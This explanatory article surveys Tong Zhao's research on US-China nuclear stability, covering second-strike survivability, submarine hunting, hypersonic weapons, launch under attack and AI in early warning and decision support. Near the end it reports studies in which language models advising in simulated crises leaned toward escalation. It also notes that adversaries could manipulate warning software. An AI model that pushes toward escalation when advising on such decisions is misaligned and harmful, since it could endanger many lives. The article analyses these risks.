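# Tong Zhao on AI, emerging technologies and nuclear risk between the United States and China

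## Who is Tong Zhao, and what is the nuclear problem between the United States and China?

Tong Zhao is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, and studies China's nuclear weapons policy. Most of this work concerns China's nuclear relationship with the United States, which has a large arsenal, much of it ready to fire. China has a smaller arsenal, which it has traditionally kept in storage and is now enlarging quickly. Each government suspects that the other might use nuclear weapons first, and no treaty limits the size of either force. Artificial intelligence complicates the relationship because it could make it faster to find weapons, read signs of an attack and choose a response.

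### Career and main works

The Carnegie Endowment's profile, *Tong Zhao*, lists a physics degree and a master's in international relations from Tsinghua University in Beijing, then a doctorate in science, technology and international affairs from the Georgia Institute of Technology. Earlier posts include the foreign affairs office of Beijing's city government and a nuclear security fellowship at Harvard. The contributors' notes in Li and Zhao's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016) place Zhao at the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center for Global Policy, Carnegie's centre in Beijing. *Tong Zhao Biography* (2022), from the American research company NSI, lists Zhao as still based in Beijing in February 2022. Zhao now works in Washington and is also a nonresident researcher at Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security.

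Zhao edited the 2016 book with Li Bin, a physicist and arms control specialist at Tsinghua. Its authors, mostly Chinese officers, weapons scientists and academics, set out to explain why Chinese and American nuclear experts so often misunderstand one another. According to Li, American analysts usually start from an enemy and measure its capability and intent, while Chinese analysts start from dangerous situations. They worry especially about "technical lagging", in which another country masters a military technology that China has not. China therefore often develops a technology to master it, without necessarily deploying it. If China still does this, its research on military AI is weak evidence that it plans to put AI in charge of anything.

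Zhao's next studies examined particular technologies. In *Reducing the Risks of Nuclear Entanglement*, Acton, Zhao and Li (2018) described how mixing nuclear and non-nuclear forces, or their support systems, can make a conventional attack look like an attack on the nuclear force. They urged China, Russia and the United States to start managing new technologies without waiting for political relations to improve. *Tides of Change* (2018) is about China's missile submarines, and *Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap on Missile Defense* (2020) is about the dispute over American interceptors.

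Zhao's later work is more political. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, Zhao (2024) reports that Chinese officials are saying more and more clearly that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues. Zhao, Acton and Li had recommended the opposite order. Zhao's newest long study, *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026), attributes the rivalry to "widening perception gaps rather than deliberate strategic design" and proposes ways to narrow them.

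None of these is a study of AI. The introduction to *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* runs through deterrence, no first use, escalation, missile defence, outer space and regional proliferation without naming it. Zhao's May 2026 essay, Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (2026), does not mention it either. Zhao's views on AI come mostly from shorter remarks:

- comments emailed to a defence news site for Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023)
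- comments to the South China Morning Post in September 2024, after China declined to sign an international declaration on human control of nuclear weapons, reproduced in APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry 'Impedes' Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (APLN is an Asia-Pacific network of disarmament advocates to which Zhao belongs)
- a podcast episode, APLN's *Face-Off*, and appearances on panels.

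The two press items together quote fewer than a dozen sentences from Zhao, nearly all about diplomacy, mainly what Beijing will sign and why it hesitates. Other analysts have written more about how AI affects the weapons themselves. Zhao's reasoning about submarines, missile defence and early warning often applies to AI, but applying it that way is an inference.

Anyone outside the Chinese leadership can also know only so much about the country's nuclear strategy. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* summarises another essay by Zhao, who notes that even many top Chinese officials and experts know little about it.

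### Warning, command and retaliation

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people, procedures, sensors and networks through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. In outline, the chain runs as follows:

1. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch. An American sensor first did this from space in May 1963.
2. Ground radars pick up the missile later in its flight and help to show where it is going.
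3. Officers compare the readings and look for a fault or a harmless explanation.
4. If the alarm still looks real, they brief the leader, who decides whether to retaliate.
5. The order goes out with codes that allow the crews to confirm it, and the crews launch.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the existing American early-warning systems as semi-automated. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, people still check and analyse the systems' reports, dealing with technical problems as they arise, and make the launch decision.

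The chain matters only if some weapons are left to fire. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, and a country with a small arsenal can lose it more easily. If, for example, an attacker could destroy 90 per cent of 200 warheads, 20 would survive. At 99 per cent, only 2 would survive, and missile defences might stop both. With 1,000 warheads, the same rates would leave 100 and 10. Real forces are less uniform, since a submarine at sea is much harder to find than a silo that satellites can photograph. But the example shows why a modest improvement in an attacker's technology can alarm a country with few weapons. That country can hide or protect its weapons better, build more of them, or prepare to fire before the incoming warheads land, a practice known as launch under attack.

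China has a declared policy of no first use, which means it promises never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances. In a November 2025 white paper, the Chinese government repeated the promise and said that it keeps its nuclear capabilities "at the minimum level required for national security" (Liang 2026).

For decades China handled its weapons in a way that matched its promise, storing the warheads separately from the missiles. According to the Program on Science and Global Security's announcement of a seminar Zhao gave in February 2026, this would in effect delay retaliation for hours or possibly days. American planning works on a much shorter timescale, which two Chinese military researchers put at 15 to 30 minutes. The safety benefit of a slow response was that a false alarm could not by itself start a nuclear war, because Chinese leaders would be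 responding to explosions that had already happened. But for China to retaliate, the warheads, the missiles and the means of bringing them together all had to survive the attack.

China still seems to follow this practice for the most part, although it is building early-warning satellites and radars that could support a faster response. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) judge that nearly all Chinese warheads are still kept apart from their launchers. They allow that a few land-based missiles may receive warheads during exercises. Some US officials have also told them that submarines carry warheads on patrol, but nobody has confirmed this. They think Xi Jinping's purge of military leaders also makes it unlikely that the military would get custody of warheads in normal times.

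Crisis stability means that neither side in a confrontation sees an advantage in striking first or hurrying. Low alert can help, because a force that cannot fire quickly gives the other side less reason to rush. But it can also hurt, because an enemy that believed it could find all the stored warheads could be tempted to attack them.

Zhao's recent writing is largely about why the two governments doubt each other on this point. As Zhao describes it, Beijing has concluded that Washington is preparing to fight a nuclear war, because Americans debate "nuclear primacy" (the ability to disarm an opponent) and American officials are interested in limiting the damage from a retaliatory strike. American strategists expect China to threaten nuclear escalation if it is losing a conventional war. China adds to that fear by building many DF-26 missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads,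 without disclosing how many have a nuclear role.

In his Foreign Affairs essay, Zhao argues that neither country relies on using nuclear weapons first. He reasons that China's conventional forces are gaining on America's in East Asia, while China expects to remain the weaker nuclear power, so using nuclear weapons first would shift the war to weapons in which the United States is stronger. American officials are less sure that China would win a conventional war, and China might abandon its peacetime pledge of no first use if it were defeated. The United States openly keeps the option of first use in extreme circumstances. Zhao's claim is about what each side plans to rely on and does not establish what either would do in desperation.

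### The size of the forces

China does not publish the size of its nuclear arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists estimated in July 2026 that China had about 620 warheads, based on satellite images, official documents and private conversations with officials.

How China's arsenal compares with that of the United States depends on which warheads are counted. Stanciuc (2026), relaying a New York Times investigation in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, gives about 1,800 deployed warheads each for the United States and Russia. Deployed warheads are those on operational missiles or at bomber bases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2025* (2025) counted perhaps 24 for China. Breaking Defense (2025) gives total inventories, which include reserves and retired weapons, of 5,177 for the United States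 and 5,459 for Russia.

The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues call that growth feasible, and existing stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium could roughly support it. But they note that the forecast appears to simply extend the growth rate of 2019 to 2023, and the Pentagon has since reported slower production. The Federation's estimate rose by only about 20 warheads between March 2025 and July 2026. To reach 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would now have to add more than 80 a year. American agencies have overestimated China's arsenal before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon's count was still in the low 200s.

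Even so, the arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, and analysts disagree about why. Many in Washington think China is racing to reach parity with the United States. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, concludes from Chinese sources that since the 1960s China's leaders have shaped the force around their judgement of who the main adversary is. Zhao puts more weight on political fear. In Zhao's account, China made its clearest commitment to faster expansion in early 2021, after the first Trump administration had attacked China's political system during the pandemic, and Beijing believes that a stronger arsenal will force Washington to treat it as a peer.

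If China is expanding its nuclear arsenal mainly because it fears its missiles would not survive an attack, American AI software that helps find those missiles will push it to build more. If it mainly wants political standing, reassurance about AI would probably do little to slow the build-up. China could also have both motives, and the public evidence does not clearly show how much each one matters.

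Formal arms control offers little help at present. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. China and the United States held a consultation on arms control in November 2023. In *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China*, Zhao (2024) called the consultation a positive step, but Beijing has consistently refused to negotiate limits. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear field might be easier to reach than other nuclear agreements.

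### Where AI can enter

*Strategic Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua, lists intelligence analysis, early warning, command links, autonomous weapons and military decision-making among the areas AI is entering. Separating three uses of AI helps in understanding the danger of nuclear war between the United States and China.

Software that sorts images and other sensor data could help an attacker locate the other side's missiles and track them as they move. This software would be part of the attacker's intelligence system, separate from any launch order, but it directly affects the other side's second-strike capability. Chinese military researchers already worry about this, according to Stanciuc's summary of a New York Times review of more than 100 studies.

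Another is interpreting warning data. Agahi sees room for AI to improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present information. The danger here is that a system could raise a false alarm or miss a real attack.

AI could also advise on the launch decision, or make it. In decision support, software sorts data, assesses threats or proposes options, and a human decides. The principle of human control rules out giving a system the authority to launch. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden endorsed that principle in November 2024, as Shanahan (2025) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, but their statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, distinguishes that decision from the wider use of AI within NC3. A leader could therefore keep to the statement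 and still rely on what software had found, filtered and recommended when deciding whether to launch.

The next three sections take these uses in turn, beginning with the search for weapons.

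## Could AI and other new technologies take away China's ability to retaliate?

Chinese strategists worry more about several American weapons used together than about any single one. Sensors and software would find China's missiles and submarines. Accurate conventional weapons would then destroy most of them, possibly without the United States using a nuclear weapon, and missile defences would stop the few missiles China still managed to launch.

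Suppose China has 100 missiles able to reach the United States. An American strike destroys 90 of them and missile defences intercept half of the other 10, so 5 arrive. If better tracking raises the number destroyed to 96, 4 survive and only 2 arrive. At those rates, China would need 250 missiles instead of 100 for 5 to arrive. A fairly small gain in tracking could therefore lead China to more than double its force.

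The same arithmetic explains why China objects to missile defences that could never stop a full-scale attack. The United States would need at least 50 interceptors to stop half of 100 missiles, but it might need only 5 to stop half of 10, plus a few more to allow for misses.

Some senior Chinese officers have been just as pessimistic. *Tides of Change* (Zhao 2018) quotes Admiral Liu Huaqing, a former vice chairman of the commission that runs China's armed forces, who thought that fewer than 10 per cent of China's land-based missiles would survive a large nuclear first strike. In 2011 other Chinese naval experts estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the weapons on land and on aircraft would survive, compared with as many as 90 per cent of those at sea. Zhao cautions that naval experts have an interest in promoting submarines and that China's mobile missiles have improved. These estimates also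 assume a nuclear attack, and a conventional attack would probably destroy fewer weapons.

According to an older analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, the United States could destroy much of China's nuclear force in a first strike. But this would only somewhat reduce the damage from China's retaliation, and China's growing number of mobile missiles could remove even that advantage.

### Hunting submarines

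China built missile submarines partly to escape this problem, but Zhao found them easier to hear than Chinese planners would like. In 2009 the US Office of Naval Intelligence judged China's main type, the 094 class, to be noisier than a Soviet submarine from the 1970s. Wu Riqiang, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, also concluded from public data that it was too noisy to survive. Zhao thinks Wu may still have underestimated how easily the submarines can be detected, because Wu assumed they would move slowly through the northern South China Sea, where background noise helps to hide them. In the quieter deep ocean, or at higher speed, an enemy could hear them from further away.

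In 2018 these submarines carried the JL-2 missile, which has a range of about 7,200 kilometres and cannot reach the continental United States from Chinese coastal waters. In a crisis, a submarine could stay near the coast, protected by Chinese ships and aircraft, or head for the Pacific through straits that American and allied forces watch closely.

American submarines trying to follow China's missile submarines would have problems too. Based on Cold War experience, some American experts estimate that the United States needs five attack submarines to follow each missile submarine, because attack submarines also need time for travel, training and maintenance. If China kept one to three missile submarines at sea, the US Navy would have to set aside 5 to 15 attack submarines. Its goal was to have 48 of them until 2016 and 66 after that, and it needed them for many other jobs. The estimate also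 assumes that they detect the missile submarine as it leaves port. If they miss it there, the search becomes much harder. Owen Cote, an American expert whom Zhao quotes, described several incidents in which the entire US Navy had to deploy to find and follow one Soviet submarine.

Unmanned vessels might make it cheaper to hunt for Chinese submarines. Zhao's chapter on these vessels is the part of the study closest to AI, since some of them can patrol for long periods without a crew or constant human control. Sea Hunter, an American surface vessel, had a reported range of 10,000 nautical miles at 12 knots. Small underwater vehicles can also work in shallow water near China's coast, where large American submarines have difficulty operating.

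In 2009 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied for the US Navy how underwater vehicles could detect and follow submarines leaving port, using a Chinese base on the Yellow Sea as an example. It concluded that slow vehicles could form an effective barrier there even if they could recognise a submarine only within about 230 metres. At that range, the method might work at a harbour mouth but would need a vast number of vehicles in the open ocean.

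Zhao found no clear evidence that unmanned technology favours the side hunting submarines, and most Chinese experts he studied did not expect it to overturn the balance under water. A missile submarine could send out its own small unmanned vehicles to listen for pursuers, imitate its sound to lead them away, or relay messages so that it could stay deep, although a large group of vehicles might reveal roughly where it was. Zhao expected China to be more vulnerable at first because its technology was behind, but he was less certain about the longer term. AI would probably help both sides too, since software that picks out a submarine's sound from background noise would help an American hunter but also help a Chinese submarine hear the hunter coming.

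Unmanned vessels are also dangerous even if they cannot find anything. A Chinese commander who discovers one near a missile submarine cannot easily ask what it is doing. In Zhao's view, the commander can realistically either leave it alone and risk the submarine, or seize or destroy it and risk a confrontation with the United States. In December 2016 a Chinese naval ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. Some Chinese analysts later said the aim was to protect missile submarines.

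The range problem has eased since Zhao's study. Kristensen and colleagues report a Pentagon estimate that the longer-range JL-3 has replaced the JL-2, so the submarines have less need to pass through the straits. In July 2026 China also test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine. But Zhao pointed out that if the submarines stay near the coast, the United States would know roughly where a missile might come from and could concentrate its radars and interceptors there.

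### Conventional weapons and missile defence

For *Conventional Challenges to Strategic Stability* (2018), Zhao studied Chinese writing on hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course in flight. A database search found 1,805 Chinese publications up to 2015 with "hypersonic weapon" or "hypersonic technology" in the title. Interest rose sharply after 2003, when the Bush administration ordered plans for quick strikes anywhere in the world.

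Xia Liping, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, summed up the common fear as "double spears" and a shield. The spears are American nuclear weapons and fast conventional weapons, and the shield is missile defence. Xia thought the combination would make the United States more willing to strike first. Chinese defence industry experts calculated that a country with limited early warning would have about 3 minutes to react to a weapon flying at Mach 10 at an altitude of 20 kilometres, and 11 minutes to react to one flying at Mach 6 at 100 kilometres.

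Some Chinese military experts doubted that hypersonic weapons were so hard to stop. Wang Jixin, from a military equipment academy, wrote that a ground radar could detect one type of hypersonic cruise missile from 800 kilometres away. At Mach 5, that would leave roughly eight minutes to respond. Wang also noted that a weapon's turning radius grows with the square of its speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the radius. Tang Zhicheng, a professor at a missile force college, argued that these weapons were good at evading defences close to the target, but that earlier in flight they were almost as vulnerable as other missiles.

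Experts also disagreed about cost. American experts expected the weapons to be so expensive that the United States would buy only a few. Several Chinese writers thought they would cost about as much as ordinary cruise missiles, so the United States could build enough to threaten China's whole force. Zhao found that neither side had fully accounted for the satellites and other systems needed to find and hit targets. AI could reduce this expense by making the data from those systems cheaper to process, but the United States would still have to build and protect the systems.

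Zhao's earliest study of the subject, *Conventional Counterforce Strike* (2011), gives another reason for caution. Zhao argued that a conventional attack was more likely to target shorter-range nuclear forces than intercontinental missiles. The journal's summary of the study, *China's Underground Great Wall and a Threat of a Conventional Strike* (Science and Global Security, 2011), adds that China's underground facilities might protect its missiles, especially the ballistic ones. So conventional weapons could seriously damage China's regional nuclear forces and still leave China able to hit American cities.

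American allies could add to the threat. Zhao (2020), in *Conventional Long-Range Strike Weapons of U.S. Allies*, suggested that hypersonic missiles could act as a "door kicker", breaking through the defences that keep foreign forces away from China's coast so that slower, more numerous weapons could follow. How much this threatens China's nuclear force depends on the number and types of missiles the allies deploy.

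American assurances have done little to calm Beijing, partly because weapons meant for one enemy can often hit another. The Obama administration said any conventional long-range missiles would be for new regional threats, such as North Korea. But China then had only dozens of missiles able to reach the continental United States, so Zhao doubted that Chinese analysts would see much difference between a stockpile large enough for North Korea and one large enough for China. Missile defence raises the same problem. Washington used to say its defences were not meant to stop China's intercontinental missiles, while openly preparing to stop China's regional ones. In January 2025 President Trump announced a much larger system called Golden Dome. Perry World House lists it as one of the ways nuclear powers are now choosing deterrence over cooperation.

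China's land-based force has grown much larger since these studies. In 2018 Zhao counted about 52 land-based launchers that might reach the continental United States. According to the Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), analysts found three fields with hundreds of new silos in 2021. Stanciuc, citing the New York Times, puts the number at about 320. AI adds little to finding silos, because they stay in one place. Silos help China's force survive mainly through their number, since an attacker has to aim at every one that might hold a missile. Better tracking is a greater threat to mobile launchers, which survive by moving before an attacker can act on an old image of their location.

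### How a conventional attack could cause nuclear alarm

An American attack could endanger the nuclear balance even if it destroyed no nuclear weapons. This is the problem that Acton, Zhao and Li call entanglement. Zhao's submarine study contains a concrete example, which could unfold in a war over Taiwan as follows:

1. The United States bombs a radio station on the Chinese coast to cut off China's attack submarines, which are threatening American ships.
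2. China's missile submarines use the same station, so Beijing also loses contact with part of its nuclear force.
3. Chinese leaders cannot tell whether the Americans intended this or whether a strike on the submarines is coming next.
4. They put other nuclear forces on higher alert, and the United States sees what looks like preparation for a nuclear attack.

Zhao had reason to take this seriously, because during the Cold War the United States looked for ways to stop Soviet leaders from sending launch orders to their submarines, and Chinese commanders know that history. But the example assumes that the two kinds of submarine share equipment. Some American experts believed they did, though China had not confirmed it. China was also developing other ways to reach its submarines, including aircraft and satellites, so losing one station might not cut them off.

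A cyberattack could cause the same alarm and leave less evidence of who was responsible. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese experts warn about an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network. Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Carnegie consulted Zhao and other experts for its 2021 study of cyber threats to NC3, but he was not an author.

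China has created some of the entanglement itself. The nuclear and conventional versions of the DF-26 look alike, as do those of the older DF-21. Zhao took this to mean that Chinese strategists had not agreed on how important it was to keep the two apart. Some Chinese analysts have also suggested putting conventional anti-ship missiles on submarines that carry nuclear missiles, although this was not government policy when Zhao wrote. If China did this, an American captain trying to protect an aircraft carrier could sink part of China's nuclear force.

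China's pledge of no first use should rule out nuclear retaliation for a conventional attack. Several Chinese experts have proposed an exception for conventional strikes on nuclear weapons. Zhao thinks this exception would be hard to apply, because such an attack might destroy only a few missiles and China would have to decide how much damage justified a nuclear response. If the United States could not tell how much that was, the threat of nuclear retaliation might not deter it.

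### What Chinese military researchers say about AI

Chinese concern about AI grew out of these older fears. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, cites a scholar at China's National Defense University who warned in 2018 that precise conventional weapons could threaten nuclear forces. The foundation adds that combining these weapons with AI creates more ways to threaten those forces.

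The broadest recent evidence is Chris Buckley's New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, published on 23 November 2026. In Stanciuc's account of it, the researchers fear that AI could speed up the whole attack, from finding the missiles to striking them. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that Beijing is deeply concerned about the risks, and Jacob Stokes, an American analyst, said the US lead in advanced chips adds to the concern. The studies are good evidence of what Chinese military researchers fear, but weaker evidence of what China's leaders believe and weaker still of what American systems can do. Military researchers, like the naval experts in Zhao's study, may also have an interest in describing a threat that their own field can help to meet.

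Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could let the United States cut its nuclear decision-making time from between 15 and 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". This is their estimate of what might become possible, not a measurement of an American capability.

A faster decision, even a correct one, would not be enough to destroy a missile on a moving launcher. A weapon flying 4,000 kilometres at Mach 10 would need more than 20 minutes to arrive. In that time, a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could travel over 20 kilometres. The attacker would have to track the launcher and redirect the weapon in flight, or use enough weapons to cover the whole area the launcher could have reached. AI could help with the tracking, but tunnels, decoys and jamming could still defeat it.

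### Does technology explain the build-up?

Zhao's later work suggests that fear of American technology is only part of the reason for China's nuclear expansion. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Zhao accepts that China spent decades trying to secure its second-strike capability. Many Chinese nuclear experts believe the danger of an arms race or a nuclear war falls when each country is vulnerable to the other. But Zhao gives more weight to Chinese leaders' fear of American hostility and their wish for equal standing.

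The timing gives this argument some support, because Chinese experts had worried about precise weapons and missile defence for many years before China's arsenal began to grow rapidly. AI is even less likely to have caused the original decision, since China was already building hundreds of silos by 2021, but it could be a reason to continue. Those who favour the technical explanation could reasonably reply that China may have wanted a safer force all along and only recently become able to afford it. Zhao wrote in 2018 that economic growth had let the military buy things it "had only dreamed about before".

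In the submarine study, Zhao also points to political motives. China's leaders decided to develop missile submarines in 1958, six years before the country's first nuclear test, and Zhao attributes the decision largely to wanting to match the major powers. Zhao also found little authoritative public research in China on how much American missile defence and conventional weapons threatened its land-based missiles. Secret studies may exist, but public arguments for the submarines relied more on general fear than on calculation.

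Both explanations can be true. Political leaders may decide that China needs a much stronger force, while officers and engineers work out what would survive an American attack. Distrust also affects how they judge the technology, because an American promise to build only a few hypersonic weapons means little to people who expect the United States to break it. Zhang's history of the arsenal supports this view. China built its 1980s force against the Soviet Union, but once its leaders saw the United States as the main adversary, planners had to account for American sensors, conventional weapons and missile defences.

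The two explanations predict different behavior, however. If China mainly wants its weapons to survive an attack, it should slow its buildup once it is confident that enough of them would. It should also respond to limits on American technology, such as Zhao's proposal that Washington promise not to hunt China's missile submarines. If China mainly wants status, it may keep building after its force is secure, until political relations improve. The evidence so far is mixed. Longer-range submarine missiles make the force safer, while the parade of September 2025, where China first showed nuclear weapons for land, sea and air together, looks more like a bid for status, though a parade can also deter an attack.

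The next few years may provide a better test of the two explanations. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, while the United States is still planning a larger missile defence. If relations improve and Golden Dome goes ahead, China's arsenal should grow more slowly under Zhao's political explanation but not under the technical one. Any slowdown would take time to appear, because China is still producing weapons it ordered years ago.

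## How would faster warning and AI change China's decision to retaliate?

Launch under attack, or firing before the enemy's warheads land, would be a large change for China, which has traditionally planned to retaliate only after they explode. Since at least 2015, Zhao has made much the same argument about it, that launching early would save some missiles but leave leaders only minutes to rule out a false alarm. Over the same period, he has come to think China is more likely to launch under attack.

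### Zhao's argument from 2015 to 2026

In a May 2015 white paper, the Chinese government first said it wanted to "improve strategic early warning" for its nuclear forces. *Strategic Warning and China's Nuclear Posture* (Zhao, 2015) suggests three possible meanings. China might want satellites and radars like those of the United States, so that it could launch its missiles before an attack destroyed them. It might want the same equipment for missile defence, because interceptors also need early notice of an attack. Or the phrase might only mean watching for signs that an enemy was mobilising for war.

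Zhao saw that launching early would make the threat of retaliation more believable, because an attacker cannot destroy missiles that have already left. But an intercontinental missile takes only about 20 to 30 minutes to fly from the United States to China, and one fired from a submarine can arrive sooner. After allowing for the time needed to carry out a launch order, Zhao estimated that Chinese leaders would have at most 15 minutes to decide.

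China's leaders might also not know what kind of attack they were facing. Sensors could show that missiles were coming without showing whether they carried nuclear warheads, or whether they were aimed at China's nuclear missiles or at an ordinary military site nearby. That would make China's pledge of no first use hard to apply. A force that has to fire within minutes may also need to keep warheads fitted to its missiles in peacetime, which makes an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

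Zhao suggested that China respond to a warning of attack by sending its mobile missiles out of their bases or moving some of them into deep tunnels. Unlike a launch, these moves could be reversed if the alarm turned out to be false. If China did want the option of launching early, Zhao advised keeping it for a serious crisis.

By 2020 some Chinese officers were openly arguing for launch under attack. In *Modernizing Without Destabilizing*, an essay on the Carnegie Endowment website, Zhao quotes the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook. The textbook says that China could launch quickly once it had confirmed that an enemy had fired nuclear missiles, and that this would not conflict with no first use because the enemy would have fired first.

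Zhao was willing to grant that point but thought launching under attack would lead to worse decisions. Leaders who wait can find out who attacked, on what scale and with what weapons, whereas launching under attack would leave them "just several minutes", which might not even be enough to check that the alarm was genuine. Retaliation could become an "almost automatic knee-jerk reaction". Zhao also thought China had less to gain from launching under attack than before, because more of its missiles were mobile and it was putting others on submarines.

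That last point is open to dispute. Anyone who accepts the more pessimistic Chinese estimates of how many land-based missiles would survive an attack will see more value in launching early. China has also built hundreds of silos since 2020, and missiles in silos cannot be moved out of danger, so launching early would save more missiles now than it would have then.

In August 2025 Zhao returned to the subject in the magazine Foreign Policy, in an article that Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 8/7/25* (2025) lists as "Is China Changing Its Nuclear Launch Strategy?". *China May Be Changing Its Nuclear Strategy* (2025), in the October print issue, is almost certainly the same article, since the author, magazine and argument match. Zhao now wrote that "certain behaviors", including China's work on advanced early-warning systems, suggested it might be preparing for launch under attack. He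 again warned of the pressure on leaders and the chance that they would misread a threat.

In February 2026 Zhao gave a seminar on the same question at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. The abstract adds technical and operational errors to the dangers, and lists geography, "emerging technologies" and adversaries' responses as obstacles to making the policy work. Neither the abstract nor the passages on early launch in the 2015 and 2020 pieces mention AI. The specific arguments about AI in Chinese early warning come from other analysts.

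Zhao's most recent and firmest statement is in *The Bomb is Back* (2026), which says that the Chinese military has moved toward positions China used to criticise, including launch under attack. In 2019 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Foreign Ministry, told an international conference that such a posture would be incompatible with no first use. Zhao concludes that Fu apparently did not know what the military was working on. Fu may instead have known and been defending the official line, but either way, a Chinese diplomat's assurance is weak evidence of what the military plans.

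### What China has built

The most careful public assessment is Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, a study for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They find that China has all three elements of a rudimentary version:

- sensors that can detect, identify and track an incoming nuclear strike
- nuclear forces that can launch at short notice
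- a command system that can process the warning, reach a decision and send out the order quickly.

They also judge that the Chinese military does not appear to have adopted the posture yet.

According to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars, which can see missiles thousands of kilometres away, could then confirm the launch. (The 90 seconds in Stanciuc's article refers to American decision-making.) If the missile flies for 25 minutes and the alert takes four, 21 minutes remain for the radars to confirm the attack, officers to brief the leader, the leader to decide and the crews to launch.

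The Pentagon also reports that in December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. It thinks China has loaded more than 100 of its new silos with missiles, very likely so that it can launch before an attack lands. The Chinese government has not confirmed this. Liang points out that the government's own document refers only to improving things such as early warning and "rapid response".

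The satellites and radars do not settle the matter, because China would need them for missile defence anyway. Zhao raised that possibility in 2015, and Asia Times (2025) reports a similar argument by the analyst Alex Richter, who thinks China is laying the groundwork for a missile shield. The loaded silos and rapid launches are harder to explain as missile defence, although a country could also practise firing quickly to retaliate soon after an attack. If China still keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, as analysts at the Federation of American Scientists believe, most of the missiles in those silos could not be launched with nuclear warheads at a few minutes' notice. China would have to fit the warheads first, perhaps during a crisis, when the United States would be watching for that.

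### What AI could do with a warning

AI could do three jobs between a satellite's warning and the leader's decision. It could combine readings from several sensors to show what is flying and where. It could classify an alarm as a real missile, a fault or something harmless. It could also give the leader a list of possible responses, which is decision support in the full sense.

Some Chinese experts welcome this. According to the Jamestown Foundation, these experts worry that too much information could overwhelm commanders during an attack, and think AI could screen the data, separate false warnings from real ones and so leave more time to decide. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites a Dalian Maritime University academic who argued in 2022 that AI would make early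 warning more reliable and misjudgement less likely. A 2018 Tsinghua University report argued that better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information when they do not trust each other and cannot guess each other's intentions.

Other Chinese experts doubt that the software would deserve this trust. There is little good data to train it on, and a model trained on few relevant examples can fail in a real crisis. An enemy could also learn how the model weighs information, then show or hide things to make it produce the wrong answer. Fake video of a country's leaders could mislead another country's intelligence agencies about a crisis. Saalman cites a Chinese specialist who worries that if nobody can see how a system reached its conclusion, leaders may doubt it in an emergency, when they have no time to check.

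The two camps are partly talking about different conditions. Engineers can study sensor noise and equipment faults in peacetime, but software that handles these well may still fail against an enemy trying to fool it. China would need the software most in a war, when an enemy is most likely to try.

Saalman's survey also shows how little people outside China know about its actual use of AI. One state missile company had begun work by 2015 on recognising targets with deep learning and combining data from several radars. The Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly tried to use AI to predict the path of hypersonic weapons. China's nuclear-capable bombers "may" have automated decision aids. Much of the survey is similarly hedged, and it documents research, contracts and likely uses more than working parts of the nuclear command system.

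A Chinese satellite with onboard AI reportedly identified small objects with 95 per cent precision in 2022. If that means 1 in 20 identifications was wrong, the satellite is useful for searching photographs but far too unreliable to justify a nuclear launch.

AI that advises on how to respond might also favour escalation. Saalman cites studies from 2024 and 2025, conducted outside China, in which language models leaned towards escalation in simulated crises, perhaps because their training texts explain how conflicts grow more often than how they calm down. Newer models may behave differently, and there is no public evidence that China uses a language model to advise on nuclear retaliation.

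### One sensor or two

The United States tries to guard against false alarms by requiring two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before it retaliates, a practice called dual phenomenology. Something that sets off a false alarm in a satellite's heat sensor is unlikely to set one off in a radar as well.

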